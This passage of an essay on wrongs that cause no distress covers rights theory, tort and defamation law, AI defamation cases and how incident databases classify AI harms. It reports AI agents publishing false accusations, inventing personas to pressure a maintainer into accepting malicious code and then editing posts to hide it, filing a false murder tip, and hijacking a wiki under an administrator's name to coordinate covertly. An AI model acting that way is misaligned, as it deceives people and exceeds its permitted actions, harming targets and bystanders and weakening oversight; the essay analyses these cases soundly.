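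These limits give sensible results for the people around Ruth. Publishing false accusations is wrong largely because they make people lose work, money and the trust of others. Dana lost money because a foundation believed one, so she has a complaint against Karl. Orland probably has none against MJ Rathbun's operator, because his trouble came from a colleague's mistake with a different AI tool.

The maintainer who starts accepting agents' code out of fear is a borderline case. If publishing the page was wrong only because the page was false, the maintainer's fear looks like a side effect. But if publishing it was also wrong because it punished Ruth for rejecting code, frightening other maintainers is very close to what made it wrong. Shambaugh described the attack on him in the second way, as an agent's attempt to bully its way into widely used software.

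### Can a crowd have rights?

Jonker agrees with Cornell that the listener was wronged but, unlike Cornell, thinks she had a right. The right belonged to "whoever" might foreseeably rely on the lie. That is one unspecified person, so the co-worker does not have to weigh many people's wishes. Similarly, someone can owe it to whoever crosses a border not to set a trap there, even if nobody ever crosses. On this view, Karl had a duty to whoever might foreseeably lose money because of a false page, and Dana turned out to be that person.

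Slavny also rejects Cornell's claim that so many rights would be unmanageable. If pressing a button would kill one random person in the world, everyone alive has a right that you not press it. But you don't need to think about billions of people separately, because a single decision not to press it respects all their rights. Likewise, if Karl had checked the page and stopped it, he would have done what he owed to Ruth, Dana and the student all at once.

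Slavny adds a case in which a runaway trolley will kill one of two people, and Ali can save only one. If the first person dies, five onlookers will see it and suffer severe post-traumatic stress for the rest of their lives, while nobody will see the other die. Slavny argues that Ali should save the first person to spare the onlookers, and that he violates their rights if he doesn't. A defender of Cornell could agree that Ali should save the first person but deny that he violates the onlookers' rights if he doesn't, because their suffering can be a reason to choose one rescue over the other without giving them a right to it.

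In a Jotwell review of Cornell's book, the legal scholar Sandy Steel finds it less clear that the listener has a legitimate grievance if the co-worker was careless about the bridge but did not lie. This point helps Karl, who was also careless and did not tell his agent to accuse anyone. People whom the page affected indirectly may therefore have a weaker complaint against him than they would against an operator who had ordered the lie.

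Karl may also owe some of them less than he owes Ruth. Slavny thinks that a wrongdoer with many victims can owe them all an apology without having to compensate them all at ruinous cost. Karl could hardly trace every reader who believed the page, but he could publish a correction at the same address at almost no cost.

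## How does the law treat wrongs that cause no distress?

Neither Ruth nor Leila was upset when an AI agent falsely accused her of taking bribes. If they sued, their lack of distress would defeat some claims but not affect others. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. Some torts protect control over one's body or home, or one's good name. Others protect peace of mind, and these are of little use to someone who felt no distress.

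### Touching someone who is asleep

Battery is intentional contact with another person, without consent, that is harmful or offensive. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, gives the example of a man who kisses a sleeping woman without waking or harming her. He is liable for battery because contact is offensive if it would offend a reasonable sense of personal dignity, whatever the victim felt. Assault means making someone expect such contact immediately, so the man would not commit assault if he only shook his fist over the woman and left while she was still asleep.

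Trespass to land, like battery, does not require proof of harm. Ripstein's intruder, who naps in someone else's bed and leaves it clean, would be liable because the tort protects the owner's control over who comes in.

Courts disagree about whether someone can be falsely imprisoned without knowing it. The *Restatement* requires the person to know about the confinement or be harmed by it, so Locke's man, who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked, would normally have no claim. But in *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988), about a woman whom soldiers detained at her home in Belfast, the House of Lords held that a prisoner need not know about the confinement. Lord Griffiths said that the law attaches supreme importance to liberty, but that someone who neither knew nor suffered harm could normally expect only nominal damages, a token sum.

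Privacy cases matter more for Priya, whose flatmate had an AI agent search her messages. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), a New Hampshire landlord hid a listening device in a couple's bedroom. The state's supreme court let them sue without alleging that anyone had listened, which suggests that Tom could not defend himself by saying that only software read the messages. But the couple had found the device and were very distressed, so their case doesn't settle what a calm victim could recover. However, in *Gulati v MGN* (2015), an English case about phone hacking by Mirror Group Newspapers, the Court of Appeal upheld damages for the loss of control over private information, separately from any distress.

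### When the victim has to mind

Intentional infliction of emotional distress is the clearest example of a claim that fails if the victim felt no distress. In most American states, the victim must prove that the defendant behaved outrageously, that the defendant intended to cause severe distress or was reckless about it, and that severe distress followed. In *Harris v. Jones*, a 1977 Maryland case, a General Motors supervisor repeatedly mocked a worker's stutter. The worker lost because he had not shown that his humiliation was severe enough.

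Judges are this strict because they don't want people to sue over every rude remark, and because distress is the only injury this tort exists to repair. But a bully can then escape liability because he picked a tough target. Ruth would certainly lose such a claim against Karl. Ivan might lose too, since Karl was careless but probably not reckless about causing severe distress.

Harassment law requires less. Teresa Harris, the plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), was a manager at an equipment rental company whose president, Charles Hardy, often insulted her for being a woman. He suggested in front of other employees that the two of them go to a Holiday Inn to negotiate her pay rise. When she complained, he apologised and promised to stop, but he started again within weeks and she left. The trial court called it a close case but ruled against her,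 partly because it did not believe she had been so offended that she suffered injury.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the law against discrimination at work applies "before the harassing conduct leads to a nervous breakdown". An employee has to show two things:

- A reasonable person would find the working environment hostile or abusive.
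- The employee personally perceived it that way.

O'Connor's reason for the second condition was that if the victim does not perceive the environment as abusive, the conduct has not actually changed the conditions of her employment. The condition concerns her judgement more than her feelings. An employee who thinks "this is abuse, and I won't let it get to me" meets it, but one who has come to regard the insults as a normal part of the job may not. Because this can be true even when years of insults made them seem normal to her, the rule has the same weakness as self-reports of distress.

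Justice Antonin Scalia joined the opinion but worried that "abusive" was too vague. He pointed out that people who sue for negligence must have suffered harm, while here abusiveness was itself the test of whether there was legal harm. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wanted courts to focus on whether the harassment made the job harder to do, without requiring the employee to prove that her productivity had fallen.

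Under British law, a victim who feels no distress may also have a claim for harassment. Under section 26 of the *Equality Act 2010*, unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, is harassment if it has the purpose *or* effect of violating someone's dignity or creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for them. According to the Act's official notes, the same test applies to unwanted sexual conduct.

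A court deciding whether conduct had this effect must consider the victim's perception, the other circumstances and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. In *Pemberton v Inwood* (2018), Lord Justice Underhill said that a tribunal should not find that conduct had that effect if the victim perceives no violation of dignity or hostile environment. But the victim can still win by proving that the harasser's purpose was to cause that effect. A colleague who sets out to degrade someone can therefore be liable even if the target laughs at him, as long as the conduct was unwanted.

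Purpose is hard to prove when software chose the words. If an operator tells an agent to humiliate a colleague because of her religion, the purpose is the operator's. If the operator only gave the agent too much freedom, the victim may have to rely on the effect, which is judged partly by her own perception. Shambaugh could not use section 26 in either case because the attack on him had nothing to do with a protected characteristic, though the philosophers' accounts of dignity do not require one.

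### Why defamation doesn't depend on hurt feelings

Defamation law protects reputation. The legal historian John Baker, whom the Supreme Court has quoted on this point, wrote that the old action for words was about "the loss of credit or fame, and not the insult". Defamation therefore requires publication, meaning that the statement must reach someone other than its target. An agent that sends a vicious email about Ruth to her colleagues may defame her even if she finds it funny. Sending the email only to Ruth would not be defamation, however much it upset her.

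For some kinds of defamation, the law presumes that publication caused damage, because it is difficult to prove what people thought or which invitations the victim missed out on. American law calls this defamation per se, and a false accusation of a crime is a standard example. The presumption helps resilient victims, who don't have to show distress or a lost job. But in American cases about matters of public concern, the victim can recover presumed damages only by proving actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires that a statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to the victim's reputation.

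### The reader who did not believe ChatGPT

The leading American case about AI and defamation was decided partly on the ground that the reader was not deceived. A journalist called Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, and ChatGPT falsely claimed that Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show about gun rights, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) that Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and about ChatGPT's mistakes, and needed only an hour and a half of further research to establish that the summary was untrue.

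Walters sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. *AI One Year On* (Tedone, 2026) lists the court's three independent reasons: the output had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters could not recover any damages.

The first reason has two parts. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman quotes the court's conclusion that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as "actual facts" without trying to verify it. ChatGPT's training data ended before the lawsuit began, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned Riehl that the output might be wrong. Separately, Riehl himself did not believe the output, and by Goldman's account the court treated this as enough to prevent a defamatory meaning.

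One of these points can hold without the other, since a gullible reader might believe something that no reasonable person would, and a sceptical one might doubt something credible. The second point is more generous to defendants because it makes the wrong depend on who happens to read the statement. But it fits a tort about reputation quite well, because Walters's reputation is unchanged if the only reader thinks no less of him.

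Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would invent things. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, no matter how careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he had not answered OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. Goldman notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts then judge it.

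Walters also conceded under questioning before trial that he had suffered no actual damages. This defeated any presumption that he had, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. A resilient target can say "it didn't bother me" and still have a damaged reputation, but saying "it did me no damage" may end the case. Shambaugh's public remarks did not concede a lack of damage.

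### The rulings of 2026

In July 2026, a Delaware court took a different view of readers who disbelieve a statement. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had sued Google over 22 statements that its AI products allegedly made about him between August and October 2025. They included claims that he had a criminal record and had taken part in the January 2021 US Capitol riot. Google did not argue that the statements were true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that Starbuck had not shown who read them.

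Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), she held that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed a defamatory statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. She also said Walters's case was different because the Georgia court had decided it after both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew. Starbuck's case had not reached that stage, so she had to assume his allegations were true and ask only whether he could possibly win.

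This explains how Adams handled allegations based on the AI's own output. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had generated a statement that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he was suing over for being unreliable. Adams answered that the output might be accurate this time, and that Starbuck would have to prove it later. She gave the same answer to his allegation that the AI had generated a statement that it was engineered to be biased against people whose politics Google's executives disliked.

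Because Starbuck is a public figure, he will also have to prove actual malice by people, not by the software. Adams explained that when the defendant is an institution, the victim must show that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with malice. Starbuck relied partly on two letters that Google's legal department received before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the letters identified the false claims and the people in charge did nothing, that could be evidence of malice. It could also be evidence of malice if an operator left an agent's false post online after a complaint.

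Unlike Shambaugh, Starbuck says he is distressed and fears that someone will attack his family. But his claim is for defamation per se, so it does not depend on those fears. The ruling decides little about AI because Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory. The parties disagree about whether the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires him to prove damage.

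A German court went further in 2026, holding Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own words. Google challenged the decision, as MediaPost reported in *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). If other courts follow the decision, companies will find it harder to argue that they merely pass along what their systems write.

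In all three cases, a company's product answered people's questions. None involved an AI agent that decided to write about a stranger and published the result itself. The nearest precedent on responsibility may be *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned wrong advice about fares from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. By the same reasoning, Karl could not avoid responsibility to Ruth by blaming his agent.

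Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions that Delaware officials announced a plan in July 2026 for a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Under such a law, someone targeted by one of these firms' agents could sue the firm itself. That would help only if the firm had money or insurance. It also would not show that the software had wronged anyone in the moral sense, since courts have long allowed suits against companies without deciding whether companies have minds.

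### 8,185 people and a list of terrorists

American courts have also had to decide whether people can sue over a risk that never came true. *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a credit reporting agency that checked people's names against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The agency compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. When one of them, Sergio Ramirez, tried to buy a car in California in 2011, a salesman refused to sell it to him because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it in her own name.

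Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A jury awarded each of them about $7,300, or more than $60 million in total, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then asked who had standing, the right to bring a claim in a federal court, which requires a "concrete" injury. By five votes to four, it divided the group over the claim that TransUnion had been careless about accuracy:

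| | People | Standing to claim damages for the inaccurate alert? |
|---|---|---|
| TransUnion sent their reports to other businesses during the seven months in question | 1,853 | Yes |
| TransUnion kept the alert in its own files during those months | 6,332 | No |

The first group had suffered a harm much like defamation, and they did not have to prove that anyone had refused them a loan. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, compared the second group's position to that of someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. To address their exposure to risk, he gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, he reasoned, she ordinarily has no grounds to sue. A person who faces a serious and imminent risk may still ask a court to order a stop to the conduct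 causing it, but cannot normally claim damages for a danger that has passed.

Kavanaugh also thought it significant that the 6,332 had apparently not known about the alerts, so many would first have learned of their "injury" when a cheque arrived. In a footnote, he left open whether someone who knew about such a risk and suffered emotionally could sue on that basis. If so, a person frightened by the risk could have a claim when someone else facing the same risk did not.

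Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. According to Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion*, he argued that TransUnion owed a duty to each of the 8,185 class members, and that breaching it was injury enough. This is very close to the philosophical definition of wronging someone. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* quotes him calling TransUnion's conduct "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress". The majority objected that Congress could then give every citizen a right to clean air and let anybody sue any polluter for $100. It thought enforcing the law for the general public was the government's job.

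The majority assumed that TransUnion had broken the law in how it treated the 6,332 people and decided only that a federal court could not award them damages for it. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing.

In an American federal court, Leila would be closer to the first group because somebody read the accusation against her. But the 3% chance of losing her job would add nothing to her claim once that risk had passed. Her claim would be more doubtful if only other software had opened the page. The Supreme Court observed that defamation generally requires evidence that someone read the document, not merely processed it.

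### Fear and lost control in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to compensation for "non-material damage", a phrase the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in the *Österreichische Post* case (2023). Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. A man who was upset that it had linked him to a particular party asked for €1,000, although the company had not passed the guess on. The court held that a victim must have suffered damage, and not only a breach of the regulation, to be entitled to compensation, but that the damage need not be serious.

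In December 2023, the court ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, in a case about hackers who stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. A month later, it ruled that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough. In that case, staff at the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person but got it back within about half an hour, and nobody seemed to have read it.

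Under these rulings, anxious people appear to fare better than calm ones, but later decisions reduce the difference. In a 2024 case about leaked Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can itself be damage, without any proof of fear. That loss is the same whether or not the person was upset by the leak. The court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation.

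English law has allowed compensation for some wrongs that cause no distress, but not for others. In *Gulati*, phone-hacking victims could recover damages for losing control of their private information. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to extend this to a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users under the Data Protection Act 1998, because the Act required proof of financial loss or distress. That decision rested on the Act's wording, so it is little evidence of whether the users had a moral complaint.

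### Fragile victims and tough ones

Under the thin-skull rule, a wrongdoer is liable for the full extent of an injury, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable to it. In the English case *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn triggered cancer in tissue that was already prone to it, and he died. His employer had to compensate his widow for the death, even though it could have foreseen only a burn.

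Under the rule, the wrongdoer bears the loss that results from the victim's weakness, because otherwise an innocent person would. But the rule doesn't turn lawful conduct into a tort. If Karl's agent had published fair criticism, Ivan's fragility would not have given him a claim. In English cases about the shock of witnessing an accident, courts first ask whether a person of ordinary fortitude would have suffered psychiatric injury.

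The law has no matching rule for resilient victims. A court does not make the defendant pay for the suffering an average person would have felt, so someone who hurts an unusually tough person usually pays less. This is defensible if damages are meant to repair a loss. The smaller sum is not a judgement that the defendant behaved better.

Criminal sentencing has a different purpose, and English judges use a broader idea of harm. Under section 63 of the Sentencing Act 2020, a court assessing the seriousness of an offence must consider the offender's culpability and any harm that the offence caused, was intended to cause or might foreseeably have caused. Suppose a man uses an AI agent to send death threats to a former colleague, hoping to terrify her, but she laughs and forwards them to the police. He caused less harm than if she had been frightened, but the court must still consider the terror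 he intended to cause.

The Sentencing Council's general guideline indicates how to combine these. If an offender intended more harm than resulted, the judge will normally go by the intended harm. If no one intended the harm, risking it is less serious than causing it. Like Frick's treatment of the drunk drivers, this approach gives weight to the outcome but still holds a lucky offender at fault. The guideline won't apply to most careless operators, though, because carelessly publishing a false accusation is ordinarily a matter for the civil courts.

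### One pound, or one dollar

Courts can award nominal damages to recognise a wrong without measuring any loss. The classic English authority is *Ashby v White* (1703). Officials in Aylesbury had stopped Matthew Ashby from voting, but the candidates he supported won anyway. Chief Justice Holt thought Ashby should still have a remedy, because "every injury imports a damage", even if it does not cost the victim a farthing. By "injury" he meant the violation of a right.

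A modern case is even closer to the philosophers' examples. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court found that the government had unlawfully detained foreign prisoners awaiting deportation, using a secret policy that contradicted its published one. The court awarded them £1 each, because the government would have detained them lawfully under the published policy anyway and they were therefore no worse off. On the counterfactual account of harm, the prisoners were wronged without being harmed, and the court still recognised the wrong and gave them a remedy.

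Nominal damages alone may not deter anybody. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a Wisconsin couple repeatedly refused to let a company deliver a mobile home across their field. The company crossed it anyway because it was the easiest route, but did not damage the land. The jury awarded the couple $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, and the state's supreme court upheld both. It reasoned that a right to keep people out would mean little if a company could ignore it for a dollar. Punitive damages might also be appropriate for an operator who knowingly let an AI agent intrude on people, but probably not for one who was merely careless.

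Courts can award nominal damages for battery and trespass, which need no proof of damage, but not for negligence, where damage is part of the wrong. A resilient target who can show only that an operator was careless, not that the carelessness caused damage, will normally have no claim.

A trial would also be an expensive way for Ruth to get a public finding that she never took bribes, though she might reasonably want that more than money. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms in Walters's case. Goldman wrote that "Life is too short to file lawsuits like this" and thought Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted that he had suffered no damage.

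## How do AI incident reports and safety rules count such cases?

Few people in Ruth's position will sue. Any record of what an AI agent did to them will probably come from the agent's developer, a government body or a public database of AI incidents. Most of these records focus on harm, so it is unclear how they should treat someone whom an agent lied to or impersonated without visibly hurting them. This problem came up in at least three cases in 2026.

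### Nineteen actions and no known harm

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it ran seven models on cybersecurity exercises, for 122 runs in all, and gave the agents access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of those runs, agents took actions on the real internet that went beyond the exercise, 19 actions in total, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

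In the most serious case, an agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project, invented several people and posed as them to press one maintainer to approve malicious code. After somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look innocent. It also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them to run malicious code. AISI had not told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a protected environment.

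The targets were the maintainer and the people who received the messages. The third parties were the project's users, who might have installed malicious code if the maintainer had been less careful.

AISI reported that it had found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had "a limited real-world effect". In a passage of the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), AISI added "to the best of our knowledge". AISI seems to have used "harm" to mean the kind of damage the attacks would have done if they had worked. The maintainer probably did suffer a small harm by Feinberg's definition, because reviewing a fake contribution takes time. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI had found no evidence that anyone was harmed, which is a broader claim than AISI's own.

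AISI's conclusion also leaves out the risk to the users. AISI itself says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If exposing people to a risk can wrong them, the users may have a complaint against AISI, which gave the agents internet access without a system for monitoring them as they worked. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, agreed about the need for monitoring but considered the experiment itself reasonable practice.

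AISI treated the targets as people owed an explanation. It worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had contacted, although it believed none of them had been harmed.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has a record of the case that seems to contradict itself. *Incident 1633* (2026) lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as parties the AI systems allegedly "harmed", but according to the description above that list, AISI identified no real-world harm. This is probably because the database uses a standard sentence to name everyone involved. The sentence has places for a system's developers, its deployers and those it harmed, but none for people whom an agent only tried to deceive.

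### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was following Anthropic's instructions to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one page was on a site where the public can send Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form for a real case, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). It left the name and contact fields empty.

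The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

The target was the police force, or whichever investigator would have read the tip. A police force is a resilient target because it can't feel distress, though its officers can be annoyed. The third parties matter more here. They include the victim's family, people with genuine information, and any passer-by who fit the description and could have become a suspect if an investigator had believed the tip.

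Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases the company found as having "minimal real-world impact". The phrase covers the whole group, including several cases on other organisations' websites. It is a fair description of the tip's effects, since no detective spent time on it.

The police did not dispute that. They objected that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported their complaint that nobody had told them for months. Anthropic and the police can both be right, because Anthropic was describing what resulted from the tip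 and the police were describing what they were entitled to expect from Anthropic.

Anthropic also judges incidents by how the model behaved. It considered these actions much less severe, in terms of alignment and security, than some earlier ones in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. When it assessed those earlier incidents, Anthropic gave weight to the fact that the models had kept to their assigned exercises and had not tried to conceal what they did. Frick similarly separates how badly someone behaved from what resulted. But Anthropic was assessing how worrying the model is, and a model's conduct can be only mildly worrying even if the company owes somebody an apology for it.

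### The administrator's name

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, and turned it into their own message board. From 26 May they made some edits under the name of a real administrator. The researchers who discovered this, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), also found an account with a name almost identical to the administrator's. The researchers did not know why the agents had done this.

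By Willison's timeline, a human moderator was already clearing AI agents' posts from a German wiki on 2 June, though The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reported that nobody noticed until late August. In mid-June, the agents began a burst of about 13,000 edits in a week, and they copied pages as the moderator deleted them.

The administrator is the nearest thing to a target because the agents used the administrator's name, although as far as anyone knows, the agents were not trying to upset the administrator or get anything from them. The third parties were the moderator, whose time the agents wasted, and any readers who mistook the agents' edits for the administrator's own.

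Suppose no reader was fooled and the administrator laughed about it. The administrator's reputation would be intact, but they would still have had no say in what appeared under their name. Ripstein objects to a stranger napping in someone else's bed for a very similar reason.

Techdirt raised a separate complaint, that OpenAI seemed to have known about the wiki for many months without disclosing it. OpenAI said it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents, according to a Reuters report summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*.

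The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents. It has at least three entries on the wiki, and none of them mentions the administrator. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) classifies the case as harm to property and disruption of a virtual community. It lists the general public as the affected group and the harm as reputational, but doesn't specify whose reputation suffered. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has the same labels but adds that the agents changed the site "without consent". OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) lists businesses as the affected group and the harm as both economic and reputational.

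AI software writes these summaries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views. Two of the three also give the wrong year for the events. The summaries are therefore poor evidence of what the OECD thinks, but anyone who uses the monitor's data to count incidents will be relying on labels like these.

### What officially counts as an incident?

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. An event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so is an AI hazard.

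By these definitions, the case AISI describes looks like a hazard if AISI's conclusion about harm is correct. But OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) classifies it as an incident "despite no successful harm", because the agents made direct attempts and put pressure on maintainers. The entry also lists human or fundamental rights among the types of harm, but doesn't specify which right.

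Another entry on the case, OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), treats the use of fake personas to deceive and discredit a developer as a violation of trust, and counts that violation as harm to the software community. Both entries use "harm" for something that sounds more like a wrong. The choice is understandable, because "hazard" suggests that nothing has happened yet, and an agent had already lied to a real person.

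The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines by their consequences:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The item about fundamental rights comes closest to covering a wrong without harm. Suppose an AI system illegally rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity after she has accepted a better job. She may have lost nothing and may not care, but using the system could still have breached her right to equal treatment.

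However, the item covers only rights that EU law protects. Using the wiki administrator's name might have breached data protection rules, but lying to a maintainer about who wrote some code probably breached no obligation of this kind. The duty to report also falls mainly on companies that provide high-risk systems or the most powerful general-purpose models, so an individual operator like Karl would not normally have to report anything. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports about high-risk systems go to the authorities and not to the public.

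California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold for reporting. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and most of the listed kinds involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing over $1 billion in damage.

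Under SB 53, one kind of critical safety incident requires no harm. A developer must file a report if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The definition does not cover a maintainer whom an agent lied to or an administrator whose name it used. This is defensible because the law is meant to prevent catastrophes, but it means that the number of reports does not measure how often AI agents mistreat people.

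### Coding a person who was not hurt

Researchers need more detailed rules to compare thousands of incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three databases, including the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, to find out whether companies had warned investors about such risks. They could match 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Half of these involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed.

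They had two AI models label the incidents and checked a sample against a human coder. Their published instructions include these rules:

- Record harm that the sources show occurred, and ignore harm that somebody only feared. (Harm alleged in a lawsuit or complaint counts.)
- Record whether the "subject most directly harmed" was an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature.
- Never treat a website, an account or data as the subject.
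- If no living entity suffered harm, enter the code "no_harm" and leave the type of subject blank.

An earlier step removes events without harm that appear only in the OECD's monitor. AISI's case would remain because it is also in the AI Incident Database. A coder who accepted AISI's conclusion would then enter "no_harm", which would leave the maintainer out of the column that shows whom incidents affect. Another coder might decide that the maintainer's lost time was a harm and enter "individual". Neither coder would list the project's users, because they only faced a risk.

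A coder can record only one type of subject, so for the wiki they would have to choose among the administrator, the moderator, the people who run the site and perhaps its readers. The Philadelphia tip became known after the period the data cover, but if it were coded "no_harm", the record would contain nothing about the victim's family. The code is still better than leaving such events out, because other researchers can find every case marked "no_harm" and read what happened.

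Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They suggest that a harm gets into these filings when it costs the company something, for example because the victims can complain or sue. If so, harms to resilient people are also less likely to be disclosed, since someone who isn't upset and does nothing costs the company very little. The study didn't record how upset people were, so it can't test this. It also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not make such filings.

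*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes software that reviews the steps an agent took and labels what went wrong. Each label has three parts: where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what real-world harm could result. The paper lists attacks on a person's dignity under psychological and emotional harm, in a list that ends with "causing distress, fear, anxiety, or trauma". It puts damage to reputation in a separate category.

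Classifying attacks on dignity as psychological harm makes sense for most victims, because such attacks usually upset people, but it works badly for a resilient target. The attack on Shambaugh would fit the reputational category, but if the list counts content as psychological harm only when it causes distress, the attack would not fit that category because he stayed calm. Most philosophers who write about dignity would reject that result.

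The part of the label about how the agent failed is more promising. It covers acting without permission, harassing people and giving false information, whether or not anybody suffers as a result. An agent that invents people to pressure a maintainer has clearly failed in this sense. But the label doesn't identify whom the agent failed, so it records bad conduct but not that a particular person has a complaint.

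The schemes would treat a person whom an agent lied to, but did not harm, roughly as follows:

| Scheme | What it covers | The person who was lied to |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Actual harm (an incident) or plausible future harm (a hazard) | At most part of a hazard, though the monitor has labelled such a case an incident |
| EU AI Act | Listed serious harms, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | Counts only if the lie led to such a breach |
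| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer | Does not count |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Harm that has occurred, and the subject most directly harmed | "no_harm", with no type of subject |
| *AgentDoG* | The agent's failure and the type of harm | The lie counts as a failure, but the person is not identified |

### The argument for recording wrongs separately

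Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) found in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that most articles about the harms of algorithms never define harm. The few that do usually borrow Feinberg's definition but overlook his distinction between harms and wrongs.

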